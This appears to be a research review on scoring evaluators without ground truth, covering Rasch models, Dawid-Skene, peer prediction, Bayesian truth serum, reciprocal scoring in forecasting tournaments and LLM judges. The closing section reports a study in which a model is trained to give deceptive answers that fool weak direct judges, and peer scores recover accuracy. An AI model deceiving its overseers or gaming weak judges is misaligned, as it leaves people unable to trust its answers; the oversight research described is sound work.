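p_k is the probability of a score of k, θ is the quality of the text, β is the difficulty of the criterion, α is the evaluator's severity, and τ_k is how hard it generally is to get a k instead of a k − 1. Software finds the values of θ, β, α and τ_k that best fit the whole table. They are measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. If a text is equally likely to get a 3 or a 4 from one evaluator, an evaluator one logit more severe will choose the 4 over the 3 only about 27% of the time.

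The model can compare two evaluators only if they rated some of the same texts or are linked through other evaluators. If two groups of evaluators share no texts, nobody can tell whether one group is harsher or had worse texts. In the German examination, two evaluators read each essay, but those pairs alone would have left three unconnected groups. The organisers linked the groups by having one evaluator rate two of the essays read by each of the other 17 evaluators.

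Evaluators differed widely in severity despite extensive training. The most severe and most lenient were 4.64 logits apart, or more than a full point on the rating scale. One candidate's raw average of 4.33 would have put them in the second-highest level, but their adjusted average of 4.84 put them in the highest.

Feedback on severity can be concrete, such as "you score about half a point lower than your colleagues would on the same texts". Eckes suggests giving it in words such as "lenient" or "severe", or on a scale from 0 to 100, because logits confuse people. An evaluator whose severity is steady may not need to change anything, because the organiser can correct for it. The Council of Europe chapter quotes a recommendation that training should aim to make evaluators consistent and accept that they will differ in severity. But the model measures severity against the panel's average, which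 it sets to zero, so if the entire panel is too generous, an evaluator with the right standard will look harsh.

The simplest check for narrow use of the scale is to count how often an evaluator gives each score. The organiser can also use the Rasch model, which predicts every rating, to check whether the ratings vary as much as they should. A fit statistic compares the squared gaps between actual and predicted ratings with the size expected under the model, and it should be about 1. Values above roughly 1.3 or 1.5 suggest erratic rating. Values below roughly 0.7 or 0.5 suggest that the ratings vary too little, perhaps because the evaluator stays near the middle of the scale, scores every criterion from one overall impression, or copies a partner.

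These statistics are more a reason to ask the evaluator a question than to correct them. Someone who gives six explanations a 3 may be avoiding decisions, or the six may be about equally good. Marquardt and Pemstein (2017) point out that experts who score concepts that can't be observed directly probably differ both in expertise and in how they interpret the scale, so an unusual spread of scores may only mean that an evaluator interprets "4" differently from the others.

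### Agreement with the panel

Suppose four evaluators rate the same six explanations, which have 250, 220, 200, 80, 60 and 40 words.

| Evaluator | Ratings | Average rating | Mean distance from the others' average | Correlation with word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 | .99 |
| B | 5, 5, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | .99 |
| C | 4, 4, 5, 2, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 | .91 |
| D | 2, 4, 2, 5, 3, 3 | 3.2 | 1.9 | −.39 |

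To find how far A's ratings are from the panel's, the organiser averages the other three evaluators' ratings of each explanation. For the first explanation these are 5, 4 and 2, which average 3.67, so A's rating of 5 is 1.33 away. The mean of these distances over all six explanations is about 0.6. The organiser leaves out A's own ratings because they would pull the average towards A and make the agreement look better than it is.

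All four are about equally severe, so a check on severity would find nothing. A check on agreement would flag D, whose ratings differ from the others' by an average of 1.9 points on a scale only four points long. An organiser might well tell D to follow the panel more closely, or drop D.

Suppose the true quality of the six explanations is 1, 4, 2, 5, 3 and 3. A is off by 4, 0, 2, 3, 1 and 2 points, or 2.0 on average. C is also off by 2.0 on average, and B by 2.3. D rated the first explanation one point too high and the other five correctly, for an average error of only 0.17. An organiser who gave feedback based on agreement would correct D, the only good judge on the panel, and reassure the other three. If the organiser also paid evaluators for agreement, D would earn less by continuing to rate accurately than by agreeing with the others.

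Similarly, in the German examination, two evaluators gave identical scores to 12 of the 20 essays they shared, the second-best agreement among the 14 pairs, but they were also the two most severe evaluators in the group. Eckes calls this the agreement-accuracy paradox and warns that pushing evaluators to agree can lower validity if they settle on superficial features. Length is an obvious candidate because everyone can see it.

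Agreement is a good standard when errors scatter around the right answer. *Criteria for performance evaluation* compared each golfer's putts with the group's average putt instead of the target, and the resulting ranking correlated with true accuracy at .89, higher than the .68 for CWS. The golfers could all see the target, and their errors largely cancelled out on average. Agreement fails for A, B and C because their errors are all in the same direction.

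The last column of the table gives the organiser a reason to suspect this, because A, B and C's ratings follow word count almost exactly, while D's do not. An organiser can correlate ratings with any feature a computer can count, such as quotations or numbers, or fit a regression, as the tournament researchers did. But these analyses provide only half of cognitive feedback, because the table does not show which features predict success, and in some collections the longer explanations really are better. The organiser can fairly tell A that their ratings track length almost perfectly and ask whether they intended that. When evaluators disagree, the fairest approach is to tell all four that they differ on explanations 1, 3 and 4 and should read them again, without saying which side is in the majority.

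### Estimating errors and answers together

A simple comparison with the panel gives every colleague's opinion the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate how accurate each evaluator is and what the right answers are at the same time. They were working with patient records, where doctors may record different answers about the same patient and the true answer is unavailable. For evaluators who call each explanation sound or unsound, the method works as follows:

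1. Take the majority verdict on each explanation as a provisional answer.
2. Treat the provisional answers as correct and estimate how often each evaluator calls a sound explanation sound, how often they call an unsound one sound, and how common sound explanations are.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each explanation is sound, so that more accurate evaluators count for more.
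4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the provisional answers, until the numbers stop changing.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example of the third step, which translates easily to explanations. Suppose 20% of explanations are sound. The first evaluator calls 75% of sound explanations sound, but also 40% of unsound ones. For the second evaluator, these rates are 65% and 30%, and for the third, 90% and 20%. The first two call a new explanation sound, and the third calls it unsound.

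If the explanation is sound, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, and multiplying by the 20% of explanations that are sound gives 0.00975. If it is unsound, the chance is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, and multiplying by 80% gives 0.0768. The probability that the explanation is sound is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about .11, even though two of the three evaluators said it was. The probability is low partly because sound explanations are rare, but it would still be only .34 if half of all explanations were sound, because the third evaluator is much more accurate than the other two.

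This allows more specific feedback than a distance from the average. An organiser can tell the first evaluator that they recognise most sound explanations but pass too many unsound ones. The method can also use evaluators whose bias is consistent. Someone who is always wrong about a yes-or-no question is as informative as someone who is always right, provided the method can recognise them. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when several annotators label the same items and the researcher suspects that each has their own systematic bias. Passonneau and Carpenter used it to label the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 crowdsourced labels for each. It gave confident answers for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed, and the crowdsourced labels cost less than half as much as those from trained annotators.

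That confidence depends on an assumption that *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies as key: evaluators' responses are independent once the true answer is fixed. If two evaluators are each wrong 20% of the time, they should both be wrong about the same yes-or-no question only 4% of the time. When they agree far more often than independence would predict, the method rates them as accurate and cannot account for a weakness they might share.

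Suppose a rating of 4 or 5 from any of the four evaluators counts as "sound". A, B and C all call the first three explanations sound and the last three unsound, so the majority does too, and the method estimates that A, B and C never make mistakes. D calls only the second and fourth explanations sound, which is one from each group of three. The method therefore estimates that D is equally likely to call an explanation sound whether it is or not, and gives D's verdicts no weight. Repeating the steps changes nothing. By the true scores, only the second and fourth explanations are sound, so D was right about all six and the others were right about three, no better than chance. Six explanations are far too few for real use, but six hundred with the same pattern would produce the same result.

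Individual bias seems to be less of a problem. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* applies a related model to readings of elbow X-rays. The model assumes that raters do not favour one diagnosis, but in tests on 1,200 simulated data sets its estimates remained reasonably accurate when raters favoured one. Shared bias is more serious, and organisers can easily forget about it once they have the output. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for states such as boredom and confusion, uses the Dawid-Skene method to obtain what it calls the ground truth for each clip. Those labels summarise the annotators' opinions and could still be wrong about who was bored.

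### Using written reasons

If two evaluators rate an explanation 4 and 2, they may disagree about it, or they may have noticed the same things but use the scale differently. The Rasch model can remove a difference in scale use that is consistent across many ratings, while written reasons can reveal such a difference in a single rating.

In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) had five crowdworkers judge the completeness of each AI-written answer to a question about a news article. The workers labelled each answer as complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing all of it, and explained their choice. They disagreed about whether one answer lacked minor or major information, but several had named the same omission, that sherpas might not return. For another answer, two workers both chose "missing major"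 but had different omissions in mind, a disagreement that their labels didn't show.

The researchers then gave GPT-4 each worker's label and reasons, along with the article and a rubric, and had it convert the worker's judgement into a score from 0 to 100 without judging the answer afresh. The rubric deducts 5 to 30 points for minor omissions, for example, and at least 40 for a major one. Three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the judgements, and GPT-4's scores were 8.1 points away from the experts' average. Scores produced by converting the four labels directly to 100, 70, 30 and 0 were 10.1 points away.

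Most of that improvement came from better spacing between the labels. When Wadhwa and colleagues ignored the individual reasons and replaced each label with its average converted score, the error was 8.4. Without the rubric, GPT-4's error rose to 12.9. Converting the scores left agreement between workers almost unchanged, with an average rank correlation of .32 compared with .33 before. This does not show that their disagreements were real, because the method did not change the scores for "complete" and "missing all". Those two labels made up 85% of the total, so the reasons could affect only the remaining 15% of judgements.

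Reasons may be more useful for feedback than for adjusting scores. An organiser can tell an evaluator, "you and your colleague noticed the same gap, but you treated it as major", which is much easier to act on than a two-point difference in ratings. Reasons can also keep an outlying rating from being dismissed. If D wrote that the first explanation makes one claim five times and never supports it, the organiser can check the explanation.

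### Rater equivalence

An organiser may also want to know how one evaluator's judgement compares with that of a larger group. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) defines rater equivalence as the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgement performs as well as a given classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The same calculation would work for a human evaluator.

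The organiser sets aside one rater's labels and measures how well the evaluator predicts them, then does the same for panels of one, two or more of the remaining raters, repeating this with many random selections. Larger panels usually predict better, and the evaluator's rater equivalence is the panel size that predicts as well as the evaluator does. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, a classifier has a rater equivalence of 1.96, which means it does as well as a panel that has two raters for 96% of items and one for the rest. The organiser must combine the panel's labels well, since a badly combined panel makes the evaluator look better than they are.

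The calculation compares the evaluator with one rater at a time because scoring against the majority would hide disagreement among readers. Suppose 60% of readers would find each explanation in a set helpful. An evaluator who always answers "helpful" agrees with a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time, but agrees with the majority of a large panel nearly every time, even though 40% of readers disagree with each answer.

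Resnick and colleagues distinguish subjective questions, where different answers can all be valid, from objective ones, which have a right answer that people may miss. An explanation's helpfulness to readers is subjective, so the goal is to match readers, and rater equivalence measures this directly. But its faithfulness to the system it describes is objective, so agreement with human raters can mislead. Suppose human labels are right 90% of the time and an evaluator agrees with them 90% of the time. The evaluator may be right every time and differ from the labels only where they are wrong. Or it may repeat all of their mistakes and add as many of its own, making it right only 80% of the time. Resnick and colleagues prove that scoring an evaluator against a finite panel of raters, however large, is not guaranteed to give the same score as scoring it against the truth.

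### Errors that everyone shares

The ratings from A, B, C and D could have come about in two ways. Either the long explanations are the good ones and D is a poor judge, or the long explanations are mostly bad and A, B and C like length. The table of ratings is the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only the table gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them. Without D, the table would not even contain a disagreement to investigate. An organiser who has only the ratings cannot detect an error that all the evaluators share, whether by averaging or by any other calculation.

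Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors matter when the evaluators are language models. Nine models from seven families of models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at .39 on average, and a standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the nine are worth:

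effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent.

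Kohli found that Dawid-Skene and voting weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct labels. People did better on the same kinds of task, with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes depending on the data set. But the majority of 100 people is itself a consensus, so any mistake that most people make would have counted as correct.

Some newer methods try to model the shared errors directly. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of true quality and hidden influences that affect several judges at once, such as a preference for wordy answers. It separates these factors by analysing how the judges' scores vary together. Across 12 public benchmarks, it reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores.

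But someone still has to decide which factor is quality. Zhao and colleagues normally choose the strongest, assuming that quality affects all the judges while other influences are weaker or affect only some of them. For A, B, C and D, the strongest factor is the liking for length. Where the assumption may fail, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the factors against a small "anchor" set of items that people have rated. These ratings add information from outside the table, but they help only if the people who gave them do not share the judges' liking for long texts.

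## Scoring evaluators by predicting one another

An organiser can also ask evaluators to predict how the others will rate an explanation, which provides information that the ratings alone don't contain. Comparing these predictions with the actual ratings gives each evaluator a score within hours, even if nobody ever learns which explanations were good. This is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that score a report by how it relates to other people's reports.

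### Paying for agreement

The simplest peer score rewards an evaluator whenever their verdict matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. Suppose an evaluator finds an explanation unsound but expects only 40% of the panel to agree. They can expect a reward 40% of the time if they honestly answer "unsound" and 60% of the time if they falsely answer "sound", so they do better by guessing the popular answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, call this method consensus scoring and point out that it gives people a reason to lie whenever they suspect they are in the minority.

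The original peer prediction method removes that reason by using each verdict as evidence about what a colleague will say. Suppose the organiser knows that the chance of a colleague saying "unsound" is 40% when an evaluator finds this kind of explanation unsound, and 20% when the evaluator finds it sound. The organiser turns each verdict into the matching forecast and gives it a Brier score. If the evaluator above honestly says "unsound", the organiser forecasts 40%, and the expected squared error is 0.24. If the evaluator lies, the organiser forecasts 20%, and the expected error rises to 0.28. The evaluator can therefore expect a better score for being honest, even when in the minority.

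But the organiser must know the 40% and the 20% beforehand. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper discussed below, describes this requirement as an obstacle. It is a serious one for explanations because each is different.

### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets the missing numbers from the evaluators. Each evaluator gives a verdict and also predicts what percentage of the panel will give each verdict. The score for a verdict is

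score = ln(actual share of the panel giving the verdict / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 60% of the panel say "sound" and the panel predicted 50%, everyone who said "sound" earns ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18. Everyone who said "unsound" earns ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. Verdicts that are more common than predicted earn more, and popularity alone earns nothing. If 90% say "sound" when the panel predicted 95%, they lose about 0.05 each.

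The argument that this rewards honesty assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. The evaluator who finds the explanation unsound expects 40% of the panel to agree, but expects colleagues who find it sound to predict a lower figure, say 20%. The panel's combined prediction would then be about 26.4%. If the evaluator is right, answering "unsound" will score ln(0.40/0.264) = 0.42 and answering "sound" will score −0.17. The evaluator therefore expects a higher score for telling the truth, even while expecting to be outnumbered. The full method also scores the predictions, which gives evaluators a reason to make them carefully.

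Prelec's proof assumes that evaluators start from the same prior beliefs and revise them by Bayes' rule in light of their own opinion, which implies that everyone with the same verdict makes the same prediction. It also assumes that the panel is so large that no one person noticeably changes the percentages, and that each evaluator believes the others are honest. Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets these conditions, and note that the predictions of like-minded people vary considerably in practice.

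So they tested whether the method works anyway. In their first experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised, from fields such as philosophy and the life sciences. A third of the items were made up. The researchers told one group that honest answers would score higher on average and that the top third of scorers would earn $25. In the control group, a random third received the $25. Some people in each group also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

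People scored with the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the control group and about as many real ones, even when they were also paid to exaggerate. They also spent longer on the survey, 7 minutes 23 seconds against 6 minutes 28 seconds. In another experiment, the researchers paid people by their scores without explaining the method, and participants claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on. This is some evidence that evaluators can learn from a score they do not fully understand.

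But these people knew whether they recognised a name and only had to be honest and attentive. An evaluator who likes long explanations can honestly report a biased opinion, and the truth serum helps with such a bias only in some circumstances. Suppose three quarters of a panel call a padded explanation sound and expect 90% of their colleagues to do the same. The other quarter recognise that it is unsound, but correctly predict that 75% will call it sound. The panel's combined prediction for "unsound" is then about 13%, well below the actual 25%, so the minority score 0.69 each and the majority score −0.14. The better judges score higher here because they predict their colleagues' answers more accurately than the majority do.

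The formula would produce the same scores if the minority disliked the explanation for a bad reason that their colleagues had not anticipated. If the whole panel likes padding and expects everyone else to like it, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, so everyone scores zero and the result gives no sign of a problem.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues developed a simpler method for scoring forecasts on questions that nobody can ever resolve, such as how many lives a policy would have saved. Organisers divide forecasters with strong track records into two teams, and each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. A forecaster who believes that the other team is skilled, careful and trying to find the truth should expect its median to be close to the truth, so their best prediction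 of that median is their own best estimate of the answer.

The method depends heavily on that belief. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each shared answer is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. The prize is the same in all three cases, so the rules give the forecasters no reason to prefer the careful answer.

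The researchers add two assumptions to rule out the two lazy equilibria. Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster, Anna, always works hard, and everyone believes that people who work hard will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie must then work hard themselves to match Anna. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog commentary on the method, describes the opposite case, in which good forecasters know that the field is full of weak ones. The good forecasters will then predict a weak answer, and everyone will converge on it.

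A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language may ignore it because the other team won't have seen it. This is less likely if teams are large and share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so organisers should keep membership anonymous or use more than two teams. They can discourage laziness by requiring everyone to contribute visibly to team discussions.

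Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with real answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. For each quantity they gave a median estimate and four other percentiles. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for being closest to the real outcomes. Another could win the same prizes for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in the IARPA tournaments. A lottery decided the prizes in the control group. The superforecasters made up a fourth group.

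| Group | Error of median estimates | Error over all five percentiles | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The figures are each group's median error, on a scale where the control group's mean is zero and lower is better. People scored against superforecasters were about as accurate on their median estimates as people scored against outcomes, and clearly more accurate than the control group. They did slightly worse over the full set of percentiles (p = .03).

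This is good evidence that predicting a panel can motivate people as well as predicting the world does. It is weaker evidence that the same holds in a closed loop, where two teams have only each other to predict. The superforecasters could win prizes for matching the real outcomes, so the standard still depended indirectly on the truth.

The researchers' other study did use a closed loop. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, both overall and under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how far their estimates were from the other team's median. The teams worked separately for two weeks, but their estimates of the lives each policy would save had a rank correlation of .83, which suggests that both the method and the forecasters were consistent.

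It is harder to say whether the forecasters were right. Later research also found that banning large gatherings had little effect, but it found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the best single policy. The order they evaluated was stricter than most real ones, which may explain the difference. Astral Codex Ten also points out that a match with the research would not be very impressive, because forecasters could find the best paper on the subject and repeat its results. Two teams that did this would also agree with each other.

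Only the forecast of total deaths without a new policy could be checked against the actual outcome. The forecasters' combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. If both teams' medians were near the combined one, a forecaster who privately expected 379,000 would have lost money by reporting it. In an anonymous survey after the tournament, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though the average difference was only about 15%.

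### A proposal to score judgements of explanations

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed extending the method from forecasts to explanations. They were planning tournaments about threats to human survival, where outcomes might take decades and policymakers would want reasons as well as probabilities. They noted that forecasting accuracy is not enough to identify good explanations, because even a forecaster who understands the main causes can be wrong.

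They proposed having teams of proven forecasters predict each other's judgements of how insightful an explanation is. For example, if an evaluator predicts that the other team will give a rationale a median rating of 7 out of 10 and the median is 4, the squared error is 9. The evaluator can learn this as soon as the other team has finished. The proposal promises such feedback within days and calls rapid accuracy feedback a prerequisite for learning. However, the evaluator would be learning about the other team's opinion, which may not improve their own judgement of explanations.

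The proposal also includes a more demanding test, the "hybrid forecasting-persuasion tournament". Each team puts forward explanations that it hopes will lead the other team to change its forecasts in the right direction. A rationale's score is the average improvement in its readers' Brier scores:

persuasiveness = average of [(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²]

Here p is a reader's forecast before reading the rationale, Δ is the change after reading it, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a reader moves from 30% to 20% and the event does not happen, the rationale scores 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. If the event happens, the rationale scores −0.15. "Persuasiveness" is a slightly misleading name, because a rationale that changes everyone's mind in the wrong direction gets a negative score.

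This would catch the problem that Schwartz and colleagues found in the earlier tournament, where highly rated tips changed readers' forecasts without making them more accurate. But it needs outcomes, so it cannot supply feedback within days on a question about 2050. Single outcomes also depend partly on luck, so it takes many readers and questions before the average is a useful measure of a rationale. The proposal therefore needs some way to connect this more trustworthy score to the fast one.

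### Shadowing

Karger and colleagues suggest "shadowing" as the connection. Whenever organisers ask a question that will take years to resolve, they also ask forecasters to predict the other team's median answer. A forecaster might give the chance that AI causes mass unemployment among office workers by 2040, and then predict what the other team will say. Organisers can score the prediction about the other team immediately and the forecast in 2040. Doing the same with questions that resolve in a year or two would show whether people who predict their peers' answers well also predict events well, and how quickly that relationship weakens for more distant events.

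Under the proposal, outcomes are the gold standard and peer scores are a silver standard, credible only when they demonstrably reduce random variation in judgements, reduce systematic bias, or help to predict objective indicators of the truth. The last condition matters most for explanations, because a panel could eliminate random variation by scoring each explanation on its word count, and nobody can measure the panel's bias without an outside standard.

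An organiser could apply shadowing to explanations. Evaluators would rate rationales for forecasts that resolve within a few months and predict the other team's ratings of the same rationales. Once the outcomes were known, the organiser could check whether the evaluators with the best peer scores had also picked out the rationales that made readers more accurate. If so, their peer scores on similar rationales about distant events would deserve some trust. If not, the organiser would learn this within months rather than decades.

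Another advantage of shadowing is that it separates an evaluator's own opinion from their prediction of other people's. Reciprocal scoring alone collects only the prediction. If an evaluator thinks a rationale is empty but knows that the other team will admire it, they should predict a high rating, and the organiser never hears the objection.

### A panel that predicts itself

The obvious worry is that teams that all rate explanations by length will predict one another's ratings perfectly and receive excellent scores. Like the three forecasters who all answer 0, they are in an equilibrium. They may not even be cheating, since they may sincerely believe that the long explanations are better.

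The formal model behind reciprocal scoring shows where this possibility gets excluded. A forecaster chooses a forecast f and an amount of effort e to maximise

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize for matching the others, and C(e) is the cost of the effort. Effort buys a private estimate of θ with random error of variance 1/e. The best forecast is an average of what the forecaster believes about θ and what they expect f̄ to be, with weights α and π. In the model, everyone's private estimate is correct on average, so both quantities equal the forecaster's own estimate, and honest reporting is best.

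Now suppose everyone's private estimate is too high by the same amount b, for example because all evaluators give an extra point for length. If nobody realises this, everyone still reports their estimate, and the average settles at θ + b. A larger prize leads people to work harder, which reduces the random error but leaves b unchanged.

If only one evaluator notices the bias, the prize discourages them from fully correcting it. Their estimate of the truth falls by b, but they still expect the others' reports to include the bias, so their best report removes only α/(α + π) of it. An evaluator for whom the prize matters three times as much as the truth will therefore correct only a quarter of an error they fully understand.

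Supporters of reciprocal scoring have three replies of unequal strength. One is that organisers should choose forecasters with excellent records who have earned each other's trust. This makes lazy guessing less likely. But a record of accurate forecasts doesn't show that someone judges explanations well, and the tournament raters who gave too much credit for length were also experienced forecasters.

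Separating the teams is another safeguard. It prevents people from copying each other or coordinating their answers, but both teams can still notice the same features of the text, such as one rationale being 300 words long and another 40. According to the proposal itself, agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

The best reply is to validate on questions that resolve, because this brings in information from outside the panel. In the tournament data, longer rationales earned higher ratings without being more accurate, and validation would have exposed this problem quickly. It works less well for explanations with no resolvable counterpart, such as an account of why a neural network produced a particular output. An organiser would then have to assume that evaluators who judge forecast rationales well also judge explanations of neural networks well.

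### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute put parts of the proposal into practice in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to write rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They could also earn bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that most of the prize money was for things other than predicting extinction.

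The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially moved the other in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The arguments may have been weak, or the readers may have been stubborn, but without outcomes we can't tell which from the tournament.

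Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. Those estimates may simply be more typical rather than more accurate. People tend to assume that others think as they do, a tendency that Bayesian truth serum relies on. Those with typical views will therefore predict the group well without any special insight, while those with unusual views will predict it badly even if they are correct. Consistent with this, the 2025 paper found that people who were strongly worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

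Some participants' comments on the announcement also suggest that quick feedback is hard to arrange. One recalled that other participants often took more than a week to reply, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning and had to rely on their notes. The same person found most other people's notes hastily written and hard to read. Another doubted that people could work through such complicated disagreements in comment threads. These delays were in discussion, not scoring, but a tournament meant to improve explanations needs both discussion and scoring.

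The institute has tried rewarding persuasive rationales and scoring predictions of forecasts. The central idea for explanations is to have evaluators predict one another's ratings of insight and learn from their errors, but no published experiment seems to have tested this yet.

The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, examined 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025. It found that superforecasters, who are selected for their past accuracy, had been about as accurate overall as subject experts. An organiser who recruits evaluators only by forecasting record may therefore be leaving out equally good judges.

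### Peer prediction for written reviews

Evaluators often write their reasons along with a rating, and two people can make the same point in different words. Until recently, peer prediction could not handle written reasons because it needed a fixed list of possible answers. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) addressed this by using a language model to estimate how much easier it is to predict one person's review after reading another's.

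Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned this idea into a measure called GEM. For a review A and another person's review B of the same work, the basic score is

score of A = ln P(B given A) − ln P(B)

The language model calculates each probability by multiplying the probabilities of B's successive words. Suppose B consists of a single complaint, that the sample is too small. If A makes the same complaint, the model might give B a probability of 5% before reading A and 30% afterwards, so A scores ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79. If A only says that the topic is important, the probability stays at 5% and A scores 0.

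A review could also help predict another by sharing its style or repeating the paper's abstract. GEM therefore first has a language model summarise both reviews in a standard style. A variant, GEM-S, also shows the model the abstract before it calculates either probability, so that the score counts only information that isn't in the abstract.

Xu and colleagues compared the scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 reviews that students had written of each other's project proposals. GEM correlated with the grades at .43, GEM-S at .48, and GPT-4o, a language model that graded the reviews directly, at .54. The instructor's grades are one person's opinion, so a second test is more revealing. In it, the researchers deliberately changed reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The table gives the changes in score, in standard deviations.

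| Change to the review | GPT-4o as grader | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Substitute a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

GPT-4o gave higher scores to reviews by an AI model that had seen only the abstract than to reviews by people who had been asked to read the paper. It also gave higher scores to padded reviews, as the human evaluators in the NeurIPS experiment had done. GEM and GEM-S did neither. Padding does not raise a review's score under either method because it does not help predict what another reviewer will say.

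The ranking still depends on which shared information the organiser excludes. Several large language models scored higher than the average human reviewer on GEM, and on GEM-S when it excluded information in the abstract. When the researchers also excluded the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, human reviewers came first. Much of the models' score had apparently come from repeating those points, which human reviewers tend not to do.

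A high score also doesn't mean a review is correct. If two reviewers misread the same equation, each one's mistake helps to predict the other's. And the method needs people on the panel. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, GPT-4o might unfairly receive the highest score.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) tests a method that works with any language model, even if its provider does not reveal word probabilities. The method asks a model whether two responses come from the same source. If it answers "same" much more often for genuine pairs than for mismatched ones, the responses share information. The method has the same limitation, because responses that share a mistake also share information.

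### Tests on language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, which can be much weaker, estimates how much each answer helps predict the others. The score has the same form as GEM's. The idea is that someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess the mistakes others will make, whereas someone who does not understand it can do little to help predict a correct answer.

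The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores over those with low scores. Four copies of a similar model produced these answers, and one copy was told to deceive. This training restored most of the lost accuracy, although the model that calculated the scores had only 135 million parameters and did not have the correct answers. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as a direct judge worked less well.

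Peer prediction was especially useful for evaluating models much stronger than the model scoring them. Direct judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest models from deceptive ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer scores still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. A clever argument can fool a weak judge, but it does little to raise a deceptive answer's peer score, which depends on how well the answer helps predict honest ones.

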